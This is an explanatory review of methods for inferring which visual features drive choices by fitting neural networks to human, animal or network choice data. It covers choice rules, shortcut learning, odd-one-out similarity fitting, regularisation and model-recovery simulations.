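# Inferring the visual features behind choices by fitting AI models

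## What it means to say that a choice depends on a visual feature

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning often want to know which properties of an image influence a choice. For example, a person might pick the friendlier of two faces, a pigeon might peck one of two buttons after looking at a pattern, or an AI system might label a photograph "horse". The choice might depend on a colour, an outline, a surface texture, or something the researchers hadn't considered. One way to find out is to fit an image-processing neural network to the recorded choices and then study the network, because its internal workings are much easier to examine than those of a person or a pigeon.

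Choice data are records of the images shown and the option chosen on each trial. The target system is the person, animal or AI system that made the choices, and the fitted model is the network (or simpler model) adjusted to predict them. A feature is a property that can vary from image to image. Much of the trouble in this work comes from attributing a feature found in the fitted model to the target system.

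### What a network is and what fitting does to it

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often setting negative values to zero. A layer's outputs for a given image are its activations. The weights are the network's parameters, and they stay the same from image to image unless the network is trained further. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, a review of networks as models of human behaviour, Ma and Peters (2020) put the number of parameters in deep networks at between a thousand and a billion. The hand-built models that psychologists usually fit have fewer than twenty.

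Fitting means adjusting the weights until the model's predictions come close to the recorded choices. The computer calculates the probability the model gave to the choices the target system made, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats. Training a network to name objects is the same procedure with different records, and Ma and Peters note that it amounts to fitting the data of an all-knowing observer. Some studies combine the two by taking a network that already names objects, freezing its weights, and fitting only a linear readout, a final set of weights that turns activations into predicted choices. Researchers rarely fit a whole network to behaviour from scratch. One would expect a powerful network to match almost any pattern of choices, so researchers learn little about the chooser from a good match.

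### Whose features?

Choices and models can be arranged in three ways that can look similar when written up. In one, the chooser is a person or an animal, and the model is a stand-in. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, fitted a small model with one weight per feature to the choices of six pigeons. They were interested in the model only as a way to find out what the pigeons attended to.

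Sometimes the goal is to explain the network itself rather than the human choices it was trained on. For example, a company might train a network on people's choices between pairs of pictures, then use it to score new pictures without asking anyone. Its engineers need to know which features raise the score, whether or not those features influenced people's choices.

An AI system can also make the choices. The researcher then fits a simpler model to them, for example with one weight each for colour, size and shape. Ma and Peters suggest fitting the same psychological model to a network's choices and to people's, and comparing the parameter estimates.

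Suppose that turning up the colour saturation of a picture raises the network's score. That answers the engineers' question about the network but leaves open a psychologist's question about people, who may have been picking photographs taken in sunshine, which also tend to have saturated colours. Even if people were proven to choose sunshine, the engineers still wouldn't know how the network scores a grey street with the saturation turned up. And if an analyst fits a simple model to the network's scores, with a weight for sunshine but none for saturation, sunshine will get a large weight because the model has no other way to account for the scores.

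### A choice rule and two objects

To get from features to predicted choices, a model needs a rule. A standard one gives each option a utility, a number for how strongly its features count in its favour, and makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

A wins with probability 0.50 if the utilities are equal, 0.88 if its utility is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which statisticians often write as a ratio. If each option has a strength *s* equal to *e* raised to its utility, A wins with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). The pigeon model has the same form, with similarity to remembered examples in place of strength.

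Suppose every pair in an experiment consists of a red round object and a green square one. Color is coded as 1 for red and 0 for green, and shape as 1 for round and 0 for square. Three choosers each follow a different rule. The table gives the probability that each chooses the red object, first for the pairs in the experiment and then for a new kind of pair.

| Utility | Red round against green square | Red square against green round |
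|---|---|---|
| 2 × red | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 × round | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 × red + 1 × round | 0.88 | 0.50 |

On the pairs in the experiment, the difference in utility is the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 predict the same choices. Collecting more choices on these pairs makes the estimate of the sum more precise, with a standard error of about 0.1 for a thousand choices and about 0.01 for a hundred thousand, but does not show how the sum divides between colour and shape. When the choice is between a red square and a green round object, the difference in utility is the weight of colour minus the weight of shape. Together, the two kinds of pair determine both weights. For example, if the sum is 2 and the chooser takes the red square 73 per cent of the time, the difference between the weights is 1, so the weights are 1.5 for red and 0.5 for round.

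### Decodable, predictive, relied on

A feature is *decodable* when someone can read its value from the system's internal activity. To test this for shape, researchers collect a model's activations, or recordings from a brain, for many objects, train a small classifier on them to tell round from square, and try it on new objects. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about shape, but the choice may not have depended on that information. Similarly, somebody who buys a car because it is red can usually also tell you how many doors it has.

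A feature *predicts* choices when knowing its value improves guesses about what the chooser will take. In the experiment above, roundness predicts the choices of all three choosers, including the one who gives it no weight, because roundness and redness always occur together.

A system *relies on* a feature to the degree that its choices change when that feature alone changes. To measure reliance on color, for example, an experimenter can repaint the red round object green, keep its outline the same, and count how often the choice changes. Most people mean reliance when they say that a choice depends on a feature, and neither of the other two claims implies it.

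A chooser's reliance on a feature also doesn't guarantee that the feature predicts its choices or that a simple classifier can read the feature out. If every object in an experiment is red, colour predicts nothing, even if the chooser relies on it heavily. And a simple classifier may be unable to read out a feature that the system uses but represents in a tangled form.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes on a black background. Colour, shape, size and orientation always went together, as in the red-and-round example, so any one of them gave the right label every time. The researchers then tested the networks on cue-conflict images, whose features point to different answers. A small blue triangle, for example, might have the size of one class, the shape of another and the colour of a third. The networks'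 answers followed colour nearly 100 per cent of the time. In two of the three network designs, answers agreed with each of the other cues 33 per cent of the time, which is chance with three labels; the third design's answers also followed size, shape and orientation to some extent. The ranking held over ten runs from different random starting weights, and when the researchers left colour out, size took its place.

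A network fitted as a stand-in for someone who chose by shape, using only pairs where colour and shape agree, will probably go by colour and still predict that person's choices on such pairs well. The list of candidate features can also leave out one that the network uses. When Scimeca and colleagues tested networks on photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. But none of these three features explained their perfect score on images like the training ones, which suggests that they also used a cue nobody had labelled.

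Pigeons can show the same bias. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained birds to tell a white triangle on red from a white circle on green, then presented the colours and forms separately. The birds pecked almost only at the colour that had gone with food. But choosers can master the same task while weighting its features differently. Castro and colleagues trained six pigeons to sort rings of five coloured circles into two categories. One decisive circle always indicated the correct category; of the other four, three indicated the correct category and one the wrong one. All six birds reached 90 per cent correct, but their scores ranged from 0 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 means that all the fitted weight lies on one feature and 1 means equal weights. Trials with circles missing supported at least part of this result. A bird with a score of 0.22 was right 89 per cent of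 the time when only the decisive circle was present, and 51 per cent, about chance, when only that circle was missing.

Fitted weights are still inferences and can be wrong, as the same bird shows. On her third day she was right on every trial that showed the decisive circle alone and at chance on the trials without it, yet the fit spread her weights widely (0.72). Castro and colleagues think that the unfamiliar test patterns diverted her attention. But the session had only four trials of one kind and eight of the other, which may have been too little data to fit five weights.

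### Held-out tests and the noise ceiling

Researchers use held-out testing to detect whether a model has only memorised its data. They fit the model to some of the choices and score it on the rest. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given that choosers disagree with each other and with themselves. For example, if a person repeatedly shown the same pair takes the red object 88 per cent of the time, no model can predict those choices correctly more than 88 per cent of the time in the long run. Ma and Peters warn that the ceiling is hard to estimate when an experiment never repeats an image, and propose using a network fitted to a very large set of choices as a practical approximation. A model that reaches the ceiling has captured everything predictable in those choices, but it can still have the wrong features. If researchers hold out some of the pairs of red round and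 green square objects, all three rules in the table reach the ceiling exactly, whichever of them produced the data.

Held-out images usually come from the same pool as the training images, so they contain the same coincidences. In a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network trained to tell them apart did very well on new images of the same kind, but images with the shapes in other places showed that it had learned the positions.

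### The horse watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. On the held-out test photographs, the two classifiers ranked pictures with a horse above pictures without one about equally well. The network's average precision, which measures this ranking on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 81.60, and the Fisher-vector classifier's was 80.45.

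The researchers then computed relevance maps, which divide a classifier's output score among the pixels of the image. For the network, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, it was concentrated in the bottom left corner, on a copyright tag that appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs and that the benchmark's creators had missed. Such a map can only suggest which feature a classifier depends on, so the researchers confirmed the tag's role by editing the pictures. With the tag cut out, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and with the tag pasted onto a sports car in a meadow, it classified the image as a horse. The network's output hardly changed when the tag was removed.

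Four in five horse photographs have no tag, and for those the same classifier relied on other features, including the hurdles on show-jumping courses. So even a single system can rely on different features in different pictures of the same category.

*Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a study of face similarity to argue that researchers should match features before they compare mechanisms. It retells the story with a neural network as the model that relied on the tag, but in the original comparison the network was the model that did not rely on it.

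Some networks do rely on similar incidental features, though. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one that used Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports a network, trained on the same horse photographs, whose relevance maps highlight the tag, although this is weaker evidence than an edited picture would be. Even the network that ignored the horse tag was influenced by the padding added to the edges of photographs, which it needs because it accepts only square images. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly when Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding method.

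## Collecting choices and fitting a model to them

A study of this kind starts with a task, and the choice of task limits what the data can reveal about features.

### The task

The simplest task offers two options. Each choice shows which option ranks higher on whatever the experimenter asked about, and the analyst can apply the logistic rule from the previous section unchanged. However, the features people use may depend on the question. The same person may go by material when picking the more expensive of two chairs and by shape when picking the more comfortable one.

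In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which shows which pair the person finds most alike. People decide for themselves what "alike" means, so the task suits researchers who want to find features they haven't thought of. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives a cat, a dog and a candelabra as a triplet with an obvious answer. It gives a knife, a table and a candelabra as an ambiguous one, perhaps because the knife and the candelabra are both metal while the table and the candelabra both furnish a room. The drawback is the number of trials, since 1,854 images form about 1.06 billion possible triplets and researchers can only sample them.

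Similarity ratings need fewer trials. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate the similarity of two photographs from 0 to 10. They used six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Each set has only 7,140 pairs, and they collected ten ratings for each pair. Ratings show how similar two images are, not just which pair is most similar, but people may use the scale differently. In a related method, multi-arrangement, participants move images around a screen until the distances between them reflect their similarity.

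In a learning task, the experimenter ties a reward or a category to one feature and watches how choices change with feedback. This shows whether people can learn to use that feature, even if they might never do so unprompted.

### Whether the choices depend on the images

A dataset can pair images with decisions and still contain little about how the images affected the decisions. Sale prices are one example, even though they are plentiful and reflect money that buyers actually spent. In *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices can stand in for visual preference. They arranged 1,596 art prints, which had sold for 10 to 395 euros, in 266 sets of six and compared the prices with rankings by three people who saw the pictures but not the prices. The six prints in a set had not been up for sale together, so no buyer had chosen among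 them.

The sets yield 3,990 pairs. In about three quarters of them, the two prints had the same price, so price could not rank them. Prices differed in the other 24.2 per cent, and the majority of annotators chose the more expensive print in only 34.7 per cent of those. Price and the majority choice therefore agreed in 335 pairs, or 8 per cent of the total.

Coin flips would agree with the majority about half the time, so 34.7 per cent is oddly low. The display order may explain this. After building the sets, Ji and colleagues discovered that each one ran from the cheapest print to the most expensive, and the annotators saw the prints in that order. Even a slight preference for the first few pictures would have favoured the cheap ones. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other (on 62 to 68 per cent of pairs, depending on which two annotators are compared). The study therefore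 gives good reason not to treat prices as visual choices, but the 34.7 per cent does not reliably measure how far taste and price diverge.

Prices also depend on provenance, demand and competition between bidders. A network fitted to prices might predict them fairly well from visible signs of a print's age or maker, and a researcher could then mistake the features that raise prices for the features people like to look at.

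Some simple checks can catch such problems before fitting. The experimenter can shuffle the positions of the images, repeat some trials, and see whether the choice follows the image or its place on the screen. After fitting, the experimenter can scramble the link between images and responses and fit again. When Peterson and colleagues did this, their models explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in the ratings, so the fitting procedure wasn't producing good scores from unrelated data.

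### The standard fit, worked through

Much of the recent work uses odd-one-out choices among triplets of images from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the dataset contains 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. The triplets have no correct answer, so the model has to predict what people picked.

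The fit starts from a frozen network. Researchers run every image through it and store the activations of one late layer in a table *X*, with a row for each image and a column for each of the layer's *p* units. A matrix of learned weights *W* transforms the rows, and the similarity of two images is the inner product of their transformed rows (multiply the entries pairwise, then add up the products). Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, write this as

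$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

An image is the odd one out when the other two form the most similar pair. A softmax, which extends the logistic rule to more than two options, turns the three similarities into probabilities:

$$P(c \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The temperature *T* sets how consistently the model picks the favourite. Suppose the similarities are 2 for *a* and *b*, 1 for *a* and *c*, and 0.5 for *b* and *c*. The model then makes these predictions:

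| Odd one out | Similarity of the other two | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order.

For example, a network with only two units might respond to the three images with *a* = (1, 1), *b* = (2, 0) and *c* = (0.25, 0.75), whose inner products are the similarities above. If *W* doubles the second unit's activations, the similarity of *a* and *c* rises from 1 to 3.25 and the other two stay the same, so the model now picks *b* as the odd one out with probability 0.74 at temperature 1. If people keep picking *b* on trials like this one, fitting will increase the second unit's weight.

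To fit *W*, the computer minimises a penalty summed over all trials. The penalty for each trial is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the actual choice. With the original similarities at temperature 1, the penalty is 0.46 if the person picked *c* and 1.96 if the person picked *a*.

### Regularisation, splitting and temperature

The final layer often has thousands of units. With 4,096 units, a full *W* contains 16.8 million weights, several times the number of choices in THINGS. Without regularisation, the model would memorise chance patterns in the data. Regularisation penalises extreme weights, and the analyst sets its strength by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out choices.

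Muttenthaler and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the penalty is very strong, all similarities shrink to zero and the model gives each of the three images a probability of one third. Avitan and Golan instead penalise departures from a *W* that multiplies every unit by the same number, so a strong penalty returns the model to the network's original similarities.

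A penalty can also produce findings about features when the choices don't support them. In the red-and-round experiment of the previous section, the choices determined only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same sum as weights of 2 and 0, but their squares add up to 2 instead of 4. A fit that penalises squared weights will therefore give colour and shape equal weights, whichever of them the chooser used.

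The analyst must next decide how to split the data into training and test sets. Each image appears in many pairs or triplets, so if the analyst holds out random pairs, the model has usually been trained on both images in other pairs. Holding out images is a stricter test. Peterson and colleagues ran both tests on a readout with one weight per unit of VGG, a widely used object-recognition network. The table gives the share of variance in people's ratings that their models explained.

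| Image set | Original network | Fitted, tested on new images | Fitted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruit | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

When the test images are new, two thirds of the apparent gain from fitting disappears for furniture, and less than half for animals. With triplets, this strict split wastes much of the data. If the analyst divides the images into three equal groups, trains on two and tests on the third, about two thirds of random triplets have to be discarded because they contain images from both the training and test groups.

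The temperature doesn't affect which image the model ranks first, but it can be adjusted to make the model's choices as variable as people's. Researchers hold it constant during fitting, because larger weights would have the same effect as a lower temperature. Avitan and Golan adjust it afterwards. They used 1,000 THINGS triplets that about 30 people each had judged, removed one person's answer at a time, and checked whether it matched the most common answer among the rest. It matched 67.8 per cent of the time, which is the noise ceiling of the dataset; chance level is 33.3 per cent. An earlier estimate of the ceiling, from 25 responses per triplet, was 67.2 per cent. They then set each model's temperature so that the option it ranked first had an average probability of 0.678 on those triplets. If every triplet were like the worked example, the temperature would be about 0.84.

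The fit pools everyone's choices, so the target system is the group of participants. If half the participants sorted by colour and the other half by kind of object, the fitted model would give weight to both features even though no individual used both.

### How far to let the fit change the network

Researchers can constrain *W* more or less tightly, and each setting reflects a different assumption about the chooser. The counts are for a layer of 4,096 units.

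| Evaluation | Weights fitted | What it assumes about the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | The network's similarities, as they stand, are the chooser's |
| Reweighting (diagonal *W*) | 4,096 | The chooser uses the features that single units carry, with different importance |
| Narrow readout (ten columns) | 40,960 | The chooser compares images on at most ten weighted mixtures of units |
| Full linear readout | 16.8 million | The chooser uses any features that weighted sums of units can express |

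Even zero-shot evaluation requires researchers to choose a layer and a similarity measure. For some networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues report whichever of two layers scored higher.

Peterson and colleagues were early users of reweighting on deep networks. They interpreted the weights as attention to different features, an idea from older models of categorisation. However, their weights generalised poorly. Weights fitted to animals explained 2 per cent of the variance in furniture ratings, while the unfitted network explained 19 per cent. Peterson and colleagues expected this, since pictures of animals provide no information about how to weight units that respond mainly to furniture. But the result fits awkwardly with the attention interpretation, because a person who habitually attends to colour, say, should do so for more than one kind of object.

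They report much better transfer when they trained on five sets and left out the sixth, with scores of 0.53 to 0.63. These numbers should be treated with caution, because the score for leaving out fruit (0.63) is higher than both the score of a model fitted to fruit and tested on new fruit (0.36) and the reliability of the fruit ratings themselves (0.57). It is hard to see how a test on fruit alone could give that result.

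Besides ratings, the reweighted similarities predicted how easily people learned groups of new photographs. Peterson and colleagues formed the groups using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and had 2,880 people learn them by trial and error. People more easily learned the groups formed from the reweighted similarities.

Muttenthaler and colleagues extended the comparison to a large collection of networks and to THINGS. Zero-shot, a network's accuracy at naming objects was almost unrelated to its accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.10). Neither making networks bigger nor changing their architecture helped. The training objective made a large difference, even between networks with identical architecture, and so did the training data. A full linear readout improved the match, and the improvement carried over to two multi-arrangement datasets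 not used in the fitting. This is better evidence than a high score on THINGS alone, because the people, pictures and task were different.

The best networks, trained on captioned pictures or on very large labelled collections, reached 60 to 61.5 per cent with the readout. Some of the remaining gap to the ceiling comes from particular concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted triplets by the property that two of the objects shared, and found that networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were especially weak on the last two.

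A full readout also makes networks harder to tell apart. Avitan and Golan compared 20 networks and found that accuracy rose with each step from zero-shot to full *W*. With full *W*, several networks came close to the ceiling and none was significantly better than all the rest. In simulations on the same data, the network that generated the choices often did not score highest. A single column of *W* also cannot be interpreted as a feature by itself, because the similarities depend only on the product of *W* with its own transpose, and rotating the columns changes neither that product nor the predictions.

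The network's weights can also be fitted to people's choices instead of being frozen. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) fitted a seven-layer network, together with a model of how evidence builds up to a decision, separately to each of 75 people. The people had played an online game in which they indicated the direction of a central bird and ignored the birds around it. Fitting on this scale was feasible because each person had completed at least 25,000 trials and the game's pictures vary in only a few ways. On held-out pictures, the models reproduced differences between people in speed and accuracy. They failed on one pattern that the overall scores would not have revealed. When the surrounding birds pointed another way, people made more errors on their fast responses, while the models made more on their slow ones.

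### When the learner's features beat the task's own

In all these studies the readout learned from people's choices, but in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) it learned from the same feedback as people. In one task, 91 participants delivered pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs and found out after each delivery whether they had picked the right dinosaur. In the other, 82 participants chose between two pictures and then saw how much each was worth. For each participant, the correct dinosaur or the reward depended on one feature, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. No picture came up twice, so people could only do well by generalising.

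The researchers took activations from 86 networks and gave each set to a simple linear learner. Before every trial, the learner trained on the pictures and outcomes the participant had seen so far, then predicted the next outcome. A second regression, with few parameters, related these predictions to the participant's choices. The researchers scored the fit on a scale where a model that guesses gets 0 and a model that gives a probability of 1 to every choice the participant made gets 1.

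The best predictors were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions. Demircan and colleagues had built the tasks from 49 features per object, and they also ran the same learner on those features. Sixteen networks, 14 of them CLIP models, predicted people's choices in the category task better than the 49 features did. Seven networks, six of them CLIP models, did so in the reward task.

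This is possible even though the 49 features determine the correct answers, because the score measures agreement with people's choices, including their mistakes, and CLIP models made some of the same mistakes. A participant learning to sort by "metallic" might go by shininess, or by whether the thing is a tool, and still be right most of the time. So participants can succeed at the task using different features from the ones the experimenter rewards. The study doesn't show which features participants used, or that people represent images as CLIP does.

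CLIP models also train on far more images than most networks, which might explain their better predictions. To check, Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images with different objectives. CLIP training still gave better predictions than SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of a picture without using text. Yet the SimCLR networks' activations were closer to the 49 features, which is odd because, across all 86 networks, those with activations closer to the features tended to predict better. Captions may carry extra information that this kind of control doesn't remove.

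The study also tested networks that other researchers had modified to be more human-like. One method, gLocal (Muttenthaler and others), adjusts a network's similarities to fit the THINGS choices while keeping each image's close neighbours in place. It helped some networks but not others, and none of the three methods tested gave a consistent gain. (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) pursues the same aim and adds a new dataset, Levels.) The ranking of networks also depended on the task. Networks that did well on the learning tasks tended to do well on THINGS odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.61 after fitting a readout. Performance on the learning tasks did not correlate with performance on a two-option task about fine visual differences, and it correlated negatively (−0.48) with a measure of whether networks use the same parts of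 a picture as people do.

### Learning the features from the choices themselves

SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) fits the choices without a network. It gives every object its own list of numbers and adjusts them until inner products between the lists, put through the same softmax, predict the choices. Two constraints make the lists readable. Each object has a value near zero on most dimensions, and no value is negative. Keeping values from going negative rules out most rotations, since they would push some values below zero. It also stops dimensions from cancelling each other out, so a large value on one dimension always makes an object more similar to others with large values on it.

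VICE, the successor to SPoSE, estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single value. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method predicts choices at least as well as SPoSE and gives more consistent dimensions across fits with different random starting values. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) describes a fit that starts with 150 dimensions. A prior assumption that most values are zero and the rest may vary widely pushes unneeded values toward zero. The program deletes a dimension when fewer than five objects have a value reliably above zero on it. The researchers repeat the fit 32 times and keep the run whose dimensions best match those of the other runs.

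On the earlier, smaller set of THINGS choices, SPoSE produced 49 dimensions and VICE 45. On the full set, VICE produced 68. The count depends on the method and the amount of data, so this result doesn't show that people judge objects by 68 features. VICE predicted about 64 per cent of the choices on the smaller set, more than any of the networks with a readout that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. But it can predict choices only for the objects in its training data, because it doesn't connect an object's values on the dimensions to the pixels of an image. It therefore can't predict how repainting a car would change people's choices.

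### A network's own odd-one-out choices

This method needs only choices, so it works on any system that can make them. Mahner and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, a version of VGG with 16 layers. They showed the network 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and recorded the activations of the layer before the output. Given three photographs, they paired the two whose activations had the largest inner product and counted the third as the odd one out. Twenty million such choices yielded 70 dimensions, close to the 68 for people. VGG-16 normally only labels pictures, so the researchers had to produce its choices by applying a rule to one layer, and a different layer or rule might have given different choices.

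The researchers rebuilt similarities from each set of dimensions, and the two results correlated at 0.55, a moderate match. To find out why, two raters from the laboratory looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension. They classed each dimension as visual (round, green), semantic (food, technology), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated the human set, while visual and mixed ones dominated the VGG-16 set. Four other networks also leaned towards visual and mixed dimensions, although CLIP did so less. Replacing the raters with a text model gave a similar pattern.

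A label such as "animal" is a guess based on a few top images, so Mahner and colleagues tested the labels that 12 other participants had given to VGG-16's dimensions. They first fitted a regression to predict the dimensions from the network's activations, so they could compute values for new images. The regression explained over 75 per cent of the variance in every dimension. They then made heat maps of the image regions that most affected a dimension, and these regions matched its label. They also steered an image generator to produce pictures with extreme values on a dimension, and these matched the label too. Finally, they edited colour, shape and background, and the dimensions mostly rose or fell as the labels implied. The edits are the strongest test because they change one property at a time, but the researchers measured their effect on the computed value of a dimension, not on new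 odd-one-out choices.

Some of the labels were wrong, or at least too simple, even though they passed all three tests. Mahner and colleagues compared similar human and network dimensions by looking for images with a high value on one and a low value on the other. The human animal dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's version was low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. The network's "string" dimension also included things that aren't string-like, and may have responded to anything thin and curved. Looking only at the highest-scoring images would hide these problems, because the labels fit those images best.

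To find out which dimensions mattered for the choices, Mahner and colleagues also deleted one dimension at a time from each fitted model and recorded how much the predicted probability of the choice changed, across 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most in the human model, and visual and mixed dimensions mattered most in the VGG-16 model. In many triplets, the two models made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. The deletions changed only the fitted models, not people's perception or VGG-16 itself, so it remains a prediction that people's choices would change in the same way.

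## Checking the method on simulated choosers whose answer is known

Researchers can't look up which features a person used, so they can't directly check whether their analysis of human choices identified the right model. They can test the analysis on a simulated chooser by having a known model make the choices, analysing these as if they came from people, and seeing whether the analysis identifies that model.

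### How two different networks can fit equally well

Suppose one network has a unit for colour and a unit for shape. A second network has a unit that responds to colour plus shape and another that responds to colour minus shape. The two contain the same information, and each unit of one is a weighted sum of the other's units. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are their tables of activations, then *X*₂ = *X*₁*A*, where *A* is a square matrix that has an inverse. Let *W*₁ be the readout fitted to the first network, and give the second network the readout *W*₂ = *A*⁻¹*W*₁. Then

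$$X_2W_2 = X_1A\,A^{-1}W_1 = X_1W_1$$

The transformed activations are identical, so the similarities and choice probabilities are identical too. This holds for every image where *X*₂ = *X*₁*A*, including images not used in the fit. Collecting more choices or testing on held-out images of this kind won't distinguish the two networks.

Only the regularisation penalty can separate them. In the two-unit example of the previous section, doubling the second unit's activations made *b* the likely odd one out. An otherwise identical network whose second unit already responds twice as strongly makes the same predictions without any reweighting. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 1² + 2² = 5 for the original network and 1² + 1² = 2 for the other. Avitan and Golan's penalty, which measures departures from multiplying every unit by the same number, is 0.5 for the original network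 and 0 for the other. A penalised fit will therefore favour the second network, although both contain the same features.

We can distinguish some of these networks by using a less flexible readout, with one weight per unit. This readout can give colour more influence than shape in the network with separate units for each, but not in the network with the sum and the difference, because both of its units mix the two features equally.

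Real networks are rarely exact remixes of each other, but large ones can still fit the training images equally well. If a layer has at least as many linearly independent units as there are training images, the equation *XW* = *B* has a solution for any table *B* with one row per training image. The analyst could write down any similarities between the training images, choose a *B* that produces them, and find a *W* that makes the network match. Any other network with enough independent units could match them too, so the analyst can't tell from the training images which network is right. Only held-out images can distinguish the networks, because those predictions depend on how each network relates a new image to the old ones.

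This situation is common. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, each fit used about 989 training images, and for 17 of the 20 networks, the layer used had more units than there were training images. The penalty and the noise in the choices keep a real fit from matching arbitrary similarities exactly, but a high score on the training images would still mean little.

### Model recovery, step by step

Model recovery measures how often an analysis picks the right model when the right model is known. Avitan and Golan ran it on the standard odd-one-out fit with a full linear readout:

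1. They fitted each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS and set its temperature so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's.
2. They made one fitted network the generator. For each of a new set of random triplets, they drew a single choice from its predicted probabilities.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to these simulated choices from scratch. The generator competed too, but without the readout it had used to produce the choices.
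4. They scored every network on held-out images, averaged over three splits of the images, and counted a success if the generator came first.

They repeated this with each network as the generator, using 30 random samples of triplets per network, for a total of 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes. Picking a network at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

The first step makes the simulation realistic because the simulated choosers then resemble people as closely as each network allows and are as inconsistent as people. Unmodified networks would differ more from each other, and choices without noise would be easier to analyse.

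With a few thousand trials, the right network ranked first in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations. The figure was still below 50 per cent at 100,000 trials, a large experiment for most laboratories. At 4.2 million trials it had levelled off just below 80 per cent, so collecting more choices of the same kind would probably not help much.

Giving every readout the same number of weights didn't improve recovery. A layer with 4,096 units normally gets a far larger *W* than a layer with 512, and this difference might have hurt recovery. To check, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 principal components, the weighted sums of units that vary most across images, so that every readout had 500 × 500 weights.

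Perhaps the exact network is too much to ask for, and the analysis can at least tell how the right network was trained. Avitan and Golan added ten networks, most of them trained on captioned pictures, and sorted all 30 by training objective: labels, images alone, or images with text. Recovery of the individual network levelled off at about 70 per cent. The winning network had the same objective as the generator in 73.7 per cent of simulations at the largest size. That is a modest result, because picking one of the 30 networks at random would give the right objective a little over a third of the time. For the broad type of architecture, convolutional network or vision transformer, the figure was 70.3 per cent. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, while a transformer uses an operation called attention to combine information from distant patches.)

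Given these figures, a comparison of fitted scores is weak support for claims in the literature such as "captions make networks more human-like", even with millions of trials. The zero-shot comparisons of networks that share an architecture, described in the previous section, don't have this particular weakness.

### Which networks win when they shouldn't

The errors were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 architecture repeatedly came first on choices that another network had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own simulated choices. The networks that the analysis often failed to recover included EfficientNet-B7, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-v2.

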